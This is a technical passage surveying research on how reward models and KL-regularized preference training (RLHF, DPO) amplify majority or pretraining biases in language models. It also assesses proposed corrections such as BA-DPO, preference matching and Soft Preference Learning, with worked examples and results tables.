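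These results are weak evidence about what an assistant would learn, because the ideal solution depends only on the gaps between scores for different answers to the *same* prompt, and Elle compared scores for the same answer to two different prompts. A reward model could take five points off every answer to a prompt in African American English without changing the trained model. The comparisons by Mire and colleagues are more relevant to training, despite their awkward translations, because they mostly hold the prompt fixed.

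Elle provides stronger evidence about pretraining. Nine language models without preference training all predicted African American English less accurately, giving each token on average about 1.75 times less probability than tokens in the standard version of the same text. So part of the disadvantage exists before any rater sees an answer. Preference data may add to it, since Mire and colleagues found that existing datasets contain little African American English. But Elle did not train any models, so the study can't show how much each stage contributes.

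### Same ratings, different models

One developer built two reward models from the same preference data, one on Meta's Llama and one on Google's Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model to versions of "Love". In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this reflects a general difference between Llama and Gemma models.

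They gave the question to ten leading reward models and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. They repeated this with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They also compared the rankings of 263 words that psychologists had classified under agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), or communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends").

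Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. This pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever. The effect size was 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, usually considered medium. But the rankings were broadly similar, differing in emphasis. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama.

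Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave to these words before anyone turned them into reward models. It was present in the instruction-tuned versions and in the purely pretrained ones. They also compared the families using the formula behind DPO. Any two language models can be treated as the "before" and "after" of training on some reward, so a reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is

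r(x,y) = β·log[π_Llama(y|x)/π_Gemma(y|x)] + c(x),

where c(x) depends only on the prompt. The raw formula gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the logarithm of the ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities, so that a token counts only if at least one model is likely to use it. In a comparison of two small models on the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" came first out of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

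Reward models released by different developers also differ in their training data and settings. To rule out these explanations, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. More data narrowed the gap, and they estimate that overcoming it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets described earlier have only 10,000 to 12,000 pairs each.

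Even training on 100,000 preference pairs did not always remove the differences that came from the starting model. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and after 100,000 pairs they still differed from both the Gemma and Llama reward models. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team had added a term to the training objective to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too.

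The controlled experiments are strong evidence that reward models inherit something from pretraining, but it is less clear how much this matters to users. Christian and colleagues infer the effect on assistants from the words that reward models score highest, and naming the greatest thing ever in one word is very different from giving advice about a job or a marriage.

### Comparing reward models with public opinion

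A developer who downloads a finished reward model gets both kinds of bias mixed together. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured the mixture by comparing seven open reward models with surveys. The main comparison used 493 questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans, with results for 60 demographic groups. The reward model scored each possible answer c to a question q, and Elle turned the scores into percentages with

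P(c|q) = exp(r(q,c)) / Σ exp(r(q,c′)),

where the sum runs over all the possible answers c′. The closer these percentages came to a group's actual answers, the higher the match, up to a maximum of 1.

How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, with scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 on questions from PRISM. But the seven models tended to match the same groups better or worse, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. They came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education.

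That may seem surprising, given how many of the known raters had degrees, but the method may be partly responsible. If a reward model's scores for the possible answers are close together, the formula gives nearly equal percentages, however the model ranks the answers. Such a model will match any group whose members are spread evenly across the answers. Several models with fairly flat scores would then match the same groups best, even if their scores didn't reflect those groups' opinions. Multiplying all of a model's rewards by ten would also change its match with every group, although the same answers would still score highest. The result is therefore weak evidence that reward models give higher scores to Southerners' views.

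Elle also tested for stereotypes, using questions such as whether a Muslim or a Christian was more likely to have planted a bomb when the text gave no evidence either way. The models varied widely. One never chose "unknown", even when that was the correct answer, and another chose it too often. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group barely changed its scores, and most models matched the groups better without the instruction. Most of these data are from the third quarter of 2024, so they may not describe current reward models.

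### Correcting for a known bias

If developers know which feature raters are biased towards, they can estimate the bias and keep it out of the trained model. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, do this by adding one term to DPO. The developer first declares the feature, such as length, and writes a rule for detecting it. Let a(y) be 1 if answer y has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each rater k has a bias θ_k, and the method assumes that the rater judges answers as if the feature were worth θ_k extra points of reward:

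P(rater k prefers y₁) = σ( r(x,y₁) + θ_k·a(y₁) − r(x,y₂) − θ_k·a(y₂) ).

Substituting DPO's expression for the reward makes the Z(x) terms cancel as before. The loss for one comparison becomes

−log σ( u + θ_k·[a(y_w) − a(y_l)] ),

where u is the quantity inside ordinary DPO's loss, the winner's β·log(π/π_ref) minus the loser's. Training adjusts the language model and the biases together. Afterwards the developer keeps the language model and can discard the biases. If nobody recorded which rater made which judgement, a single θ can serve for everyone.

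BA-DPO's added term changes how much the model learns from each comparison. Suppose two answers are equally good but raters have a bias of 1 towards long ones, so the long answer wins 73% of the time. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every comparison a weight of 0.5, so the long answers' more frequent wins push the model towards length. Once BA-DPO has estimated the bias correctly, it gives a win for the long answer a weight of 0.27 and a win for the short one a weight of 0.73. Their effects cancel because 73% × 0.27 equals 27% × 0.73. When both answers are long or both are short, BA-DPO gives the comparison the same weight as DPO.

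Ferrara and colleagues first tested this on biases they had planted themselves. They signed each answer in an existing dataset with a first name that signals a gender and a race. Sixty simulated raters then voted with a known average bias of about 1 towards women's names and towards names common among Black Americans. In a second test, they used 30,847 judgements by 227 real raters from MultiPref and declared length as the bias. The ranges in the table cover two versions of the method, one with a single shared bias and one that also estimates each rater's deviation from it.

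| Measure | Model | Reference | DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's name | Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 50% | 96% | 54–55% |
| Woman's name | Llama, 8 billion | 47% | 97% | 49% |
| Black-coded name | Qwen, 0.5 billion | 52% | 99% | 60–61% |
| Black-coded name | Llama, 8 billion | 52% | 99% | 55–56% |
| Answer length in tokens | Qwen, 0.5 billion | 289 | 385 | 335–341 |
| Answer length in tokens | Llama, 8 billion | 310 | 378 | 344–347 |

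After ordinary DPO, a model that had chosen evenly between signatures almost always chose the same one. BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of that shift without lowering the answers' score from a separate reward model. The test favoured BA-DPO because the simulated raters voted according to the formula it assumes.

With real raters, BA-DPO removed 45 to 51% of the extra length. Removing all of it might be wrong, since a longer answer is sometimes better. R-DPO, an earlier method designed only for length, removed 77 to 89%, but its models undervalued long answers compared with the raters' own choices on new pairs. On that test, the smaller BA-DPO model was close to neutral, while the larger one still overvalued long answers, about as much as R-DPO's undervalued them. Methods that adjust for disagreement among raters don't solve the problem, because a bias that all raters share produces no disagreement.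 One such method, Group-DRO, left the extra length untouched.

The method can only remove a bias that someone has named in advance and can detect in the text. Length is easy to measure, but a preference for answers that agree with the user is harder to detect because that requires knowing what the user believes. When Ferrara and colleagues named only one of the two planted biases, the other stayed in the model and the named one was corrected less completely.

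Someone must also decide whether the preference is a bias, because the data can't show whether raters overvalue long answers or long answers really are better. If every rater's bias toward a feature, such as length, goes up by 1 and the feature's true value goes down by 1, the predicted votes stay the same. In practice, BA-DPO starts with the biases at zero and the language model identical to the reference model, and ends with the feature about as common as it was at the start. This preserves any bias from pretraining. Developers can set a different target, such as equal use of men's and women's names, but they have to choose it themselves.

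Deciding what counts as bias is easy for names in a signature. It would be much harder for the ratings that Ali and colleagues collected, in which Black participants found the same answers more emotionally aware than White participants did. BA-DPO could estimate how much two groups of raters differ, but not which group is biased, if either is.

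## Why does training amplify the majority's preferences, and can the penalty be changed to stop it?

Xiao and colleagues showed that a language model trained on a reward model's scores will usually misrepresent how many people prefer each answer. This happens even if the raters report what they really like, there are enough of them to measure every preference precisely, and the reward model predicts their choices perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the language model almost never gives the answers that a minority prefers. Better raters and more data can't prevent this, because the training objective causes it.

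### How a majority grows

Take two answers to one prompt, and let p be the share of raters who prefer the first. A perfect reward model separates their scores by log(p/(1−p)), so the ideal solution gives them the odds

π(y₁|x)/π(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] · (p/(1−p))^(1/β).

The exponent 1/β causes the amplification. At β = 1, the raters' odds enter the formula unchanged. At β = 0.1, training raises them to the tenth power, and at β = 0.01, to the hundredth. If 80% of raters prefer coffee to tea, their odds are 4 to 1, and training at β = 0.1 raises that 4 to the tenth power, which is about a million.

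| Raters who prefer coffee | Reference model recommends coffee | Trained model, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |
| 51% | 50% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 1% | 4% | 99.99% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

With an even reference model and β = 0.1, a 61% majority is enough to give coffee 99% of the recommendations. At β = 0.01, a 51% majority is enough to give it nearly all of them.

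*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) extends the formula to more than two answers, with p as the share of people who like an answer best. Its example is a hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the reference model starts out equally likely to give each answer, training at β = 0.1 makes the model choose the minimum wage 99.996% of the time. The other three options share the remaining 0.004%, although 45% of people prefer one of them. The leading answer is amplified even when it lacks a majority. If the shares were 30, 25, 25 and 20%, the model would choose the first option about 75% of the time.

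Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. The exponent is exactly 1/β only if the rewards keep the scale that the Bradley–Terry fit gave them. Halving every reward at β = 0.1 would lower the exponent from 10 to 5, which would still turn an 80/20 split into 99.9/0.1. Stopping training early also reduces the distortion but, as Xiao and colleagues point out, can't eliminate it, because training still moves the model toward a distorted target.

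### What the reference model contributes

Setting β to 1 reproduces the raters' split only if the reference model is equally likely to recommend either option. If it recommends coffee 1% of the time and four in five raters prefer coffee, a β of 1 raises this to just 4%, because the strong penalty preserves the reference model's bias. Lowering β to 0.1 weakens the penalty so much that the model recommends coffee 99.99% of the time, which magnifies the majority's preference.

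Some value of β in between will give the right answer for this one prompt. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two answers become equally likely when β equals the difference between their rewards divided by the difference between the logarithms of their reference probabilities. Here that is log 4 / log 99, or about 0.30. At a β of about 0.23, coffee would get 80%.

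But a developer normally uses one β for every prompt, and the right value varies by prompt. The right β is 1 when the reference model is evenly split. If the reference model already recommends coffee 99% of the time, no β will work, because training can only increase coffee's share.

The last row of the table shows a case that β can't affect. When people like two answers equally, the answers earn equal rewards, and the trained model keeps the reference model's ratio between them. GX-Chen and colleagues discuss this mainly for mathematics, where every correct answer earns the same reward, so training leaves an unusual correct method as rare relative to the usual one as it was before. The same applies to matters of taste: if people are evenly split between coffee and tea but the pretraining text mostly recommended tea, the trained model will still mostly recommend tea.

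To measure how lopsided reference models are in practice, Xiao and colleagues generated two answers to each prompt and compared how likely the reference model was to write each one. The reference model often gave one answer nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.7, an answer with 20 extra tokens is over 1,000 times less likely.

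This is weaker evidence of lopsided *opinions* than it seems. A model can recommend coffee in thousands of wordings, each very unlikely. We can learn little about how often the model recommends each drink by comparing one long recommendation of coffee with one short recommendation of tea. To measure that, the researchers would have had to group answers by what they recommend.

### Why collapse can happen with or without the penalty

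Xiao and colleagues attribute the bias to the KL penalty, but they also prove that removing the penalty causes total collapse, where the model always gives the highest-scoring answer and a 51/49 split in preferences becomes 100/0.

The two claims are compatible because the KL penalty does two things at once. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) separates them:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y|x)·log π_ref(y|x).

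H(π) is the entropy, −Σ π(y|x)·log π(y|x). It is zero if the model always gives the same answer and highest if all answers are equally likely, so this term rewards variety. The second term rewards answers that the reference model would be likely to give. Removing the penalty removes both terms, and nothing then limits how far the model favours the majority's preferences. Keeping the penalty preserves some variety but also pulls the model towards the reference model's biases, which Xiao and colleagues object to. Because β controls the weight of both terms, lowering it to reduce the reference model's influence also reduces the reward for variety.

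Confusing the two effects leads to contradictory advice. Raheja and Pochhi cite Xiao and colleagues' result that removing the penalty leads to collapse, but elsewhere in their survey they attribute mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's answers, to overly strong KL penalties. A very strong penalty only keeps the trained model close to the reference model, so it produces a collapsed model only if the reference model had already collapsed.

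Papers also differ on what counts as collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents it, because every answer the reference model might give keeps a probability above zero. That is true, but in the 80/20 example tea's probability falls to about one in a million, so the model would probably never suggest tea to a user who asked for a drink every day for a lifetime.

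*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* also traces collapse to the standard reinforcement-learning objective. This objective explains the amplification better than the penalty does. The penalty is to blame for the reference model's bias, but its only part in the majority's growth is that its weight is usually too small to prevent it.

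### Other divergences as penalties

Researchers have tried replacing the KL divergence with other measures of distance between two models. The ordinary penalty averages over the trained model's answers. The forward KL divergence averages over the *reference* model's answers, so it heavily penalises a trained model that almost never gives an answer the reference model often gives. Many people expect it to preserve variety for this reason. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its ideal solution:

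π(y|x) = β·π_ref(y|x) / (Λ − r(x,y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability now falls in inverse proportion to its shortfall in reward, which is much gentler than an exponential. With an even reference model and an 80/20 split, coffee gets 76% at β = 1, 96.5% at β = 0.1 and 99.6% at β = 0.01.

At β = 0.1, tea's share is 3.5%, compared with 0.0001% under the ordinary penalty. But the majority's share still grows, and the split doesn't match the raters' even at β = 1, where it did under the ordinary penalty. Xiao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a broad family of penalties called f-divergences. All of them leave the reference model's bias in place, and only the ordinary KL divergence reproduces the raters' split when the reference model is evenly split and β is 1.

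GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that variety depends mainly on the penalty weight, the reference probabilities and the gaps between rewards, not on the type of KL divergence. The example suggests that the type can matter a good deal for a minority, but changing it doesn't solve the problem.

### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues instead asked which penalty would make the trained model reproduce the reward model's preferences exactly. They call this preference matching. For a prompt with several possible answers, it requires

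π(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)) / Σ exp(r(x,y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. With two answers, this gives each one the share of raters who prefer it.

Their proof starts with an unknown term R(π) that training adds to the reward and that depends on an answer's probability. Training then maximises Σ πᵢ·(rᵢ + R(πᵢ)), where πᵢ is the probability of answer i and rᵢ is its reward, and the probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so the quantity

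rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢ·R′(πᵢ)

must be the same for every answer. Preference matching also requires rᵢ to equal log πᵢ plus a constant. Putting the two conditions together gives

R(π) + π·R′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of π·R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π leaves

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The constants don't affect training. C₁ adds the same amount whatever the model does, and so does C₂/π, because multiplying it by π and adding up over k answers always gives k·C₂. Only −log π matters, and its average is the entropy. The objective is therefore to maximise

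E[r(x,y)] + H(π(·|x)).

Xiao and colleagues show that the solution is essentially the same if R may also depend on the answer it applies to. The KL penalty doesn't fit this form because its extra term, log π_ref(y|x), varies between answers. The weight on the entropy must also be exactly 1, since any other weight would raise the raters' odds to a power again. The result assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

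When Xiao and colleagues used this objective to train OPT-1.3B, a Meta model with 1.3 billion parameters, the model stopped writing recognisable English. Its perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the tokens it writes, was about 2,344 with preference matching and about 7 with the KL penalty. Meta's larger Llama-2-7B did better, with a perplexity of 7.15 under preference matching and 5.48 under the KL penalty, but one of its sample answers repeated the word "thank" hundreds of times.

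Preference matching has a problem because almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible strings of ten tokens. Scoring a meaningless string 20 points below a sensible one makes it about 500 million times less likely, which is far too little to offset the number of such strings. Under ordinary RLHF, the reference model prevents this by giving meaningless strings tiny probabilities. Preference matching removes that protection along with the reference model's bias.

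Even among sensible answers, the entropy term spreads probability across wordings rather than opinions. Suppose there are ten good ways to recommend coffee for every good way to recommend tea, and the reward model gives every recommendation of the same drink the same score. An 80/20 preference for coffee then becomes about 98/2, because each wording gets its own share of the probability and coffee has ten times as many wordings.

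Xiao and colleagues partly reintroduced the reference model to get readable text. Their conditional version applies the entropy term to text to which the reference model assigns a probability above a threshold, and a KL penalty to everything else. In theory, the trained model matches the reward model's preferences among the answers above the threshold.

They tested this on Anthropic's public data of 112,000 training comparisons and 12,500 test cases. For each test prompt, they generated two answers and compared the language model's relative probabilities for them with the reward model's preference between them. The preference-matching divergence is the KL divergence between these two distributions, averaged over prompts. A perfect match scores 0. The table gives the best result for preference matching in each setting.

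| Model | β | Method | Preference-matching divergence | Tokens per answer | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | Ordinary RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 1.05 | 4.82 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | Preference matching | 1.57 | 254 | 0.79 | 5.64 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | Ordinary RLHF | 1.16 | 110 | 1.85 | 6.81 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | Preference matching | 0.68 | 229 | 1.71 | 7.08 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | Ordinary RLHF | 1.17 | 89 | 1.84 | 6.64 |
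| OPT-1.3B | 1 | Preference matching | 0.89 | 241 | 1.57 | 6.78 |

Xiao and colleagues emphasize improvements of 29% for Llama (from 2.23 to 1.57) and 41% for OPT (from 1.16 to 0.68). The OPT figure doesn't show that the model came closer to the raters' own split, because in these experiments the researchers divided the learned reward by β and treated the result as the preference to be matched. At β = 0.1, this turns a predicted 80/20 split into a target of 99.9999/0.0001, which is the amplification that preference matching is supposed to prevent. Xiao and colleagues defend the rescaling by arguing that learned rewards are imperfect and may need recalibrating. At β = 1, where the target is the reward model's own prediction, the improvement for OPT is 24%.

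The remaining divergence of 1.57 is large. A model would score about the same if it gave all its probability to an answer that only 21% of people prefer. As described earlier, the measure is also weak because it compares the probabilities of two particular wordings, and differences in length strongly affect those probabilities.

Two other results are hard to reconcile with the aim of preserving variety. Entropy fell in all three comparisons, although the method is supposed to reward it, and the answers became more than twice as long. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model may be concentrating on text above the threshold.

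The formula may explain the length. An ordinary KL penalty is zero for a token that is as likely as it was in the reference model, but the entropy term adds a small bonus of −log π for the same token, so a longer answer can receive a larger total bonus.

The thresholds are also a problem. Xiao and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, but an answer of 100 tokens almost never has a probability that high. They presumably applied the thresholds to single tokens, but the proof covers only whole answers. At a threshold of 0.5, each step rarely has more than one qualifying token, so there is almost nothing to match.

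### Separate weights for variety and closeness

Slocum and colleagues keep both parts of the KL penalty but give each its own weight. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

E[r(x,y)] + α·H(π(·|x)) + β·Σ π(y|x)·log π_ref(y|x).

Here α sets the reward for variety, and β sets the pull towards the reference model. When the two are equal, this is ordinary RLHF. When α is 1 and β is 0, it is preference matching. The ideal solution is

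π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x,y)/α),

so for two answers the odds are

π(y₁|x)/π(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)]^(β/α) · (p/(1−p))^(1/α).

The amplification now depends on α alone. The method also has a version without a reward model, which minimises

−log σ( α·log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] − β·log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Setting α equal to β turns this back into DPO.

Raising α resembles raising the temperature, a setting that developers already use to vary a model's answers. Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities of each token separately, so an unsuitable token can appear at any point and spoil the rest of the answer. Soft Preference Learning flattens the probabilities of whole answers without changing their order of likelihood. Slocum and colleagues call the ratio α/β the global temperature.

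At β = 0.1, the value used in their experiments, the formula gives these results for an 80/20 preference for coffee:

| Entropy weight α | Global temperature | Coffee, if the reference model gives it 50% | Coffee, if the reference model gives it 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary DPO) | 1 | 99.9999% | 99.99% |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 99.999% | 99.96% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 97% | 91% |
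| 1 | 10 | 80% | 72% |

Reproducing the raters' split from an even reference model requires an α of 1, which means a global temperature of 10. A lopsided reference model still has some influence at that setting, but much less than before.

The main experiment used Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on Anthropic's data. Slocum and colleagues had each version write 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, then compared the methods on three measures of quality, each paired with three measures of variety. One measure of variety was how much the answers disagreed logically, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off between quality and variety than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine pairings. On six, it also beat DPO with sampling methods that filter out unlikely tokens.

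The difference is easiest to see in the stories the models wrote about a doctor and a close relative. The model trained with ordinary DPO repeatedly wrote about a "Dr. Amelia". Raising the ordinary temperature to 1.4 produced other names, but also strings of nonsense. Soft Preference Learning at a global temperature of 2 also varied the characters, and its output stayed mostly readable, though not always sensible. For example, an answer about social class at the same setting included the phrase "In this see-saw, each civilization appears to be divided".

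Variety can also help a model solve problems when it has many attempts. On the hardest questions in a grade-school mathematics set, ordinary DPO found the right answer 49% of the time within 128 attempts, and raising the ordinary temperature improved this to 54%. Soft Preference Learning reached 58% at a global temperature of 1.1 but only 43% at 1.2. On medium problems, ordinary DPO did better than Soft Preference Learning both on the first attempt (9% against 6% at a global temperature of 1.1) and within 128 attempts (85% against 81%). Adding one of the filtering methods gave mixed results on hard problems.

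On multiple-choice tests, DPO made the model overconfident, and higher global temperatures corrected this without much change in accuracy.

These results show that separating the weights can make a model less repetitive with a modest loss of quality, but they are much weaker evidence that it protects minority preferences. Slocum and colleagues found that the method worked best at settings between ordinary DPO and proportional representation, and most of their examples use a global temperature of 2 or less. At a temperature of 2, tea would get about 0.1% of the recommendations. That is about 1,000 times its share under DPO, but 200 times smaller than the 20% share of people who prefer it.

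Neither set of experiments tested whether a trained model reproduces a known split among real people. Anthropic's data couldn't support such a test, because they normally contain only one person's choice for each comparison. The models are also small and old by current standards. Xiao and colleagues expect preference matching to work better in larger models, but the largest they tested had 7 billion parameters.

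### Changing the reward

Two more recent methods modify the reward and leave the KL penalty as it is. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, first sets a threshold for a good answer. It then picks an anchor z, the good answer that the reference model is most likely to write, and replaces the reward of every good answer y with

r(x,z) + β·[log π_ref(z|x) − log π_ref(y|x)].

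The bonus is larger for good answers that the reference model is less likely to write. It exactly cancels the reference model's influence, so all good answers become equally likely. Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues report that this improved quality and variety in language models and in models that design molecules.

For matters of opinion, the threshold method differs from preference matching because it ignores how many people prefer each answer that passes. If coffee and tea both pass, each gets half of the recommendations, whether 51% or 80% of people prefer coffee. This protects a minority whose favourite answer is good enough to pass. Like preference matching, the method treats every wording as a separate answer.

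*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by that outcome's current probability. Rare outcomes then count for more, and training settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards. The KL penalty is then needed only to control how close the model stays to the reference model, not to prevent collapse.

This method needs rewards with a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores don't have. Suppose 70% of raters prefer coffee, and the reward model scores coffee at 2 and tea at 1.15. Probabilities proportional to these scores would give coffee 63%. Adding 5 to both scores wouldn't change the preferences they describe, but it would lower coffee's probability to 53%. Using exp(r) as the reward would give the correct 70% and make the method equivalent to preference matching.

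### When amplification is useful

A model that reproduced the raters' split exactly would also reproduce their mistakes. Suppose every rater would agree on the correct answer on reflection, but a fifth of them misread the question and chose the wrong one. A model that matched the recorded 80/20 split would give the wrong answer one time in five, while a model trained the ordinary way at β = 0.1 would almost never give it. Slocum and colleagues defend some amplification on these grounds, comparing it to a majority vote that cancels out individual errors. They suspect that noise in the data is one reason their models got worse at high entropy weights.

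The argument is right about factual questions, and Xiao and colleagues accept it for those. They ask for preference matching only where there is no single correct answer and the response depends on opinion or taste. But noise doesn't justify as much amplification as training usually produces. In the earlier example, where 70% of people prefer coffee and a fifth of the recorded answers are coin tosses, the recorded split is 66/34. With an even reference model, a β of about 0.78 would restore the true 70/30 split, while a β of 0.1 would produce a 99.9/0.1 split.

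Slocum and colleagues support their claim that the data are noisy with the often repeated figure of 37% disagreement. That figure appears to measure disagreement between workers and researchers, and it doesn't show how often raters contradict themselves. If a rater consistently says they prefer tea, training that removes this preference from the model's answers discards a real opinion rather than noise.

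The developer would then need to amplify majority preferences strongly for arithmetic prompts and little or not at all for prompts about drinks. A single α or β can't do that, and many requests mix questions of fact with questions of preference. Someone who asks how to treat back pain needs correct medical facts, but may also have to choose between exercise and surgery, a choice on which informed people reasonably differ.

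## Does a single averaged reward serve people well on average?

Amplification and the proposals for limiting it both start from the share of raters who prefer each answer. That share doesn't measure how much the answers matter to people. If most people slightly prefer one answer and a few badly need the other, the popular answer can do less good overall. A reward fitted to everyone's choices may therefore mislead even a developer who only wants the highest average benefit.

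### How strength of feeling gets lost

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B by 0.1, on a utility scale from 0 to 1, and the other 20% prefer B by 1.0. On average, B is better by 0.2 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12. Each person picks A with probability σ(κ·[u(A) − u(B)]), where u is that person's utility and κ measures how strongly differences in utility affect choices.

At κ = 10, people in the majority pick A about 73% of the time, and people in the minority almost never do. Overall, A wins 58.5% of the comparisons. The reward model therefore scores A higher by log(58.5/41.5), or 0.34, and a model trained at β = 0.1 from an even reference model gives A about 97% of the time. The small β amplifies a lead here too, but here the leading answer is the worse one.

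The strength of the minority's preference barely affects the comparison data because the logistic curve flattens out when preferences are strong. If they preferred B by only 0.5, half as much, they would still pick it 99.3% of the time, and A would win 58.6% of comparisons instead of 58.5%.

More reliable choices make this worse:

| Choice sharpness κ | Majority picks A | Minority picks B | A wins overall |
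|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 47% |
| 5 | 62% | 99.3% | 49.9% |
| 10 | 73% | 99.995% | 58.5% |
| No errors | 100% | 100% | 80% |

People waver more when they care less, so their wavering helps show how strongly they feel. If raters never waver, their choices show only how many people prefer each option. The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same κ, but in real data a person who always picks B may care a great deal or may just be careful.

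### A reward model as a vote count

A rater's income, mood and instructions can all affect their choice without appearing in the reward model's input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such influences hidden context. They imagine a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to leave it out. Poorer students then lose advice they need to pay for college, while the majority gains a little convenience.

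Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to come up and that the reward model can give each answer any score. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a beats b),

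with both sums running over the other answers b. The left side rises with r(a), so an answer that wins more often gets a higher score.

With two answers, the Borda count simply follows the majority of choices. With three or more, it can overrule the majority. Suppose people rank three drinks like this:

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Coffee | Tea | Water |
| 40% | Tea | Water | Coffee |
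| 10% | Coffee | Water | Tea |
| 5% | Tea | Coffee | Water |

Suppose 55% of people prefer coffee to tea, 60% prefer coffee to water, and 90% prefer tea to water. Tea then wins 67.5% of its comparisons on average and coffee wins 57.5%, so the reward model ranks tea first. That may be a sensible recommendation, since 40% of people like coffee least. But if the developer had left water out, coffee would have ranked first, even though nobody's opinion of coffee or tea would have changed.

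Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the Borda count gives the same order as average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because the grant matters enormously to a few people. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons of answers, even with unlimited data. They see some benefit in discounting strong feelings, though, because a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

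In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) calculate how much each person's preferences count toward the fitted reward. They assume that utilities are linear in an answer's features and that the differences between paired answers follow a bell curve. The fitted reward is then proportional to a weighted average of people's utilities. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) across pairs, where p is the probability that they pick the first answer. A pair contributes 0.20 to that average if the person is 73% sure of their choice, and 0.01 if they are 99% sure.

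Under the assumptions of Aouad and colleagues, a person's weight in the reward model eventually falls in inverse proportion to the strength of their preferences. Weight times strength therefore levels off at a constant above zero, so a very strong preference still counts, but only as much as one firm vote. Aouad and colleagues go too far when they conclude that, in the limit of very strong preferences, the model ignores the people who care most.

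### Reward models that output a range

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that give each answer a distribution of scores. In one version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and the model predicts that answer a beats answer b with probability

Φ( (m_a − m_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the input affects how people judge the answer. A second version divides the possible scores into fixed levels and learns a probability for each.

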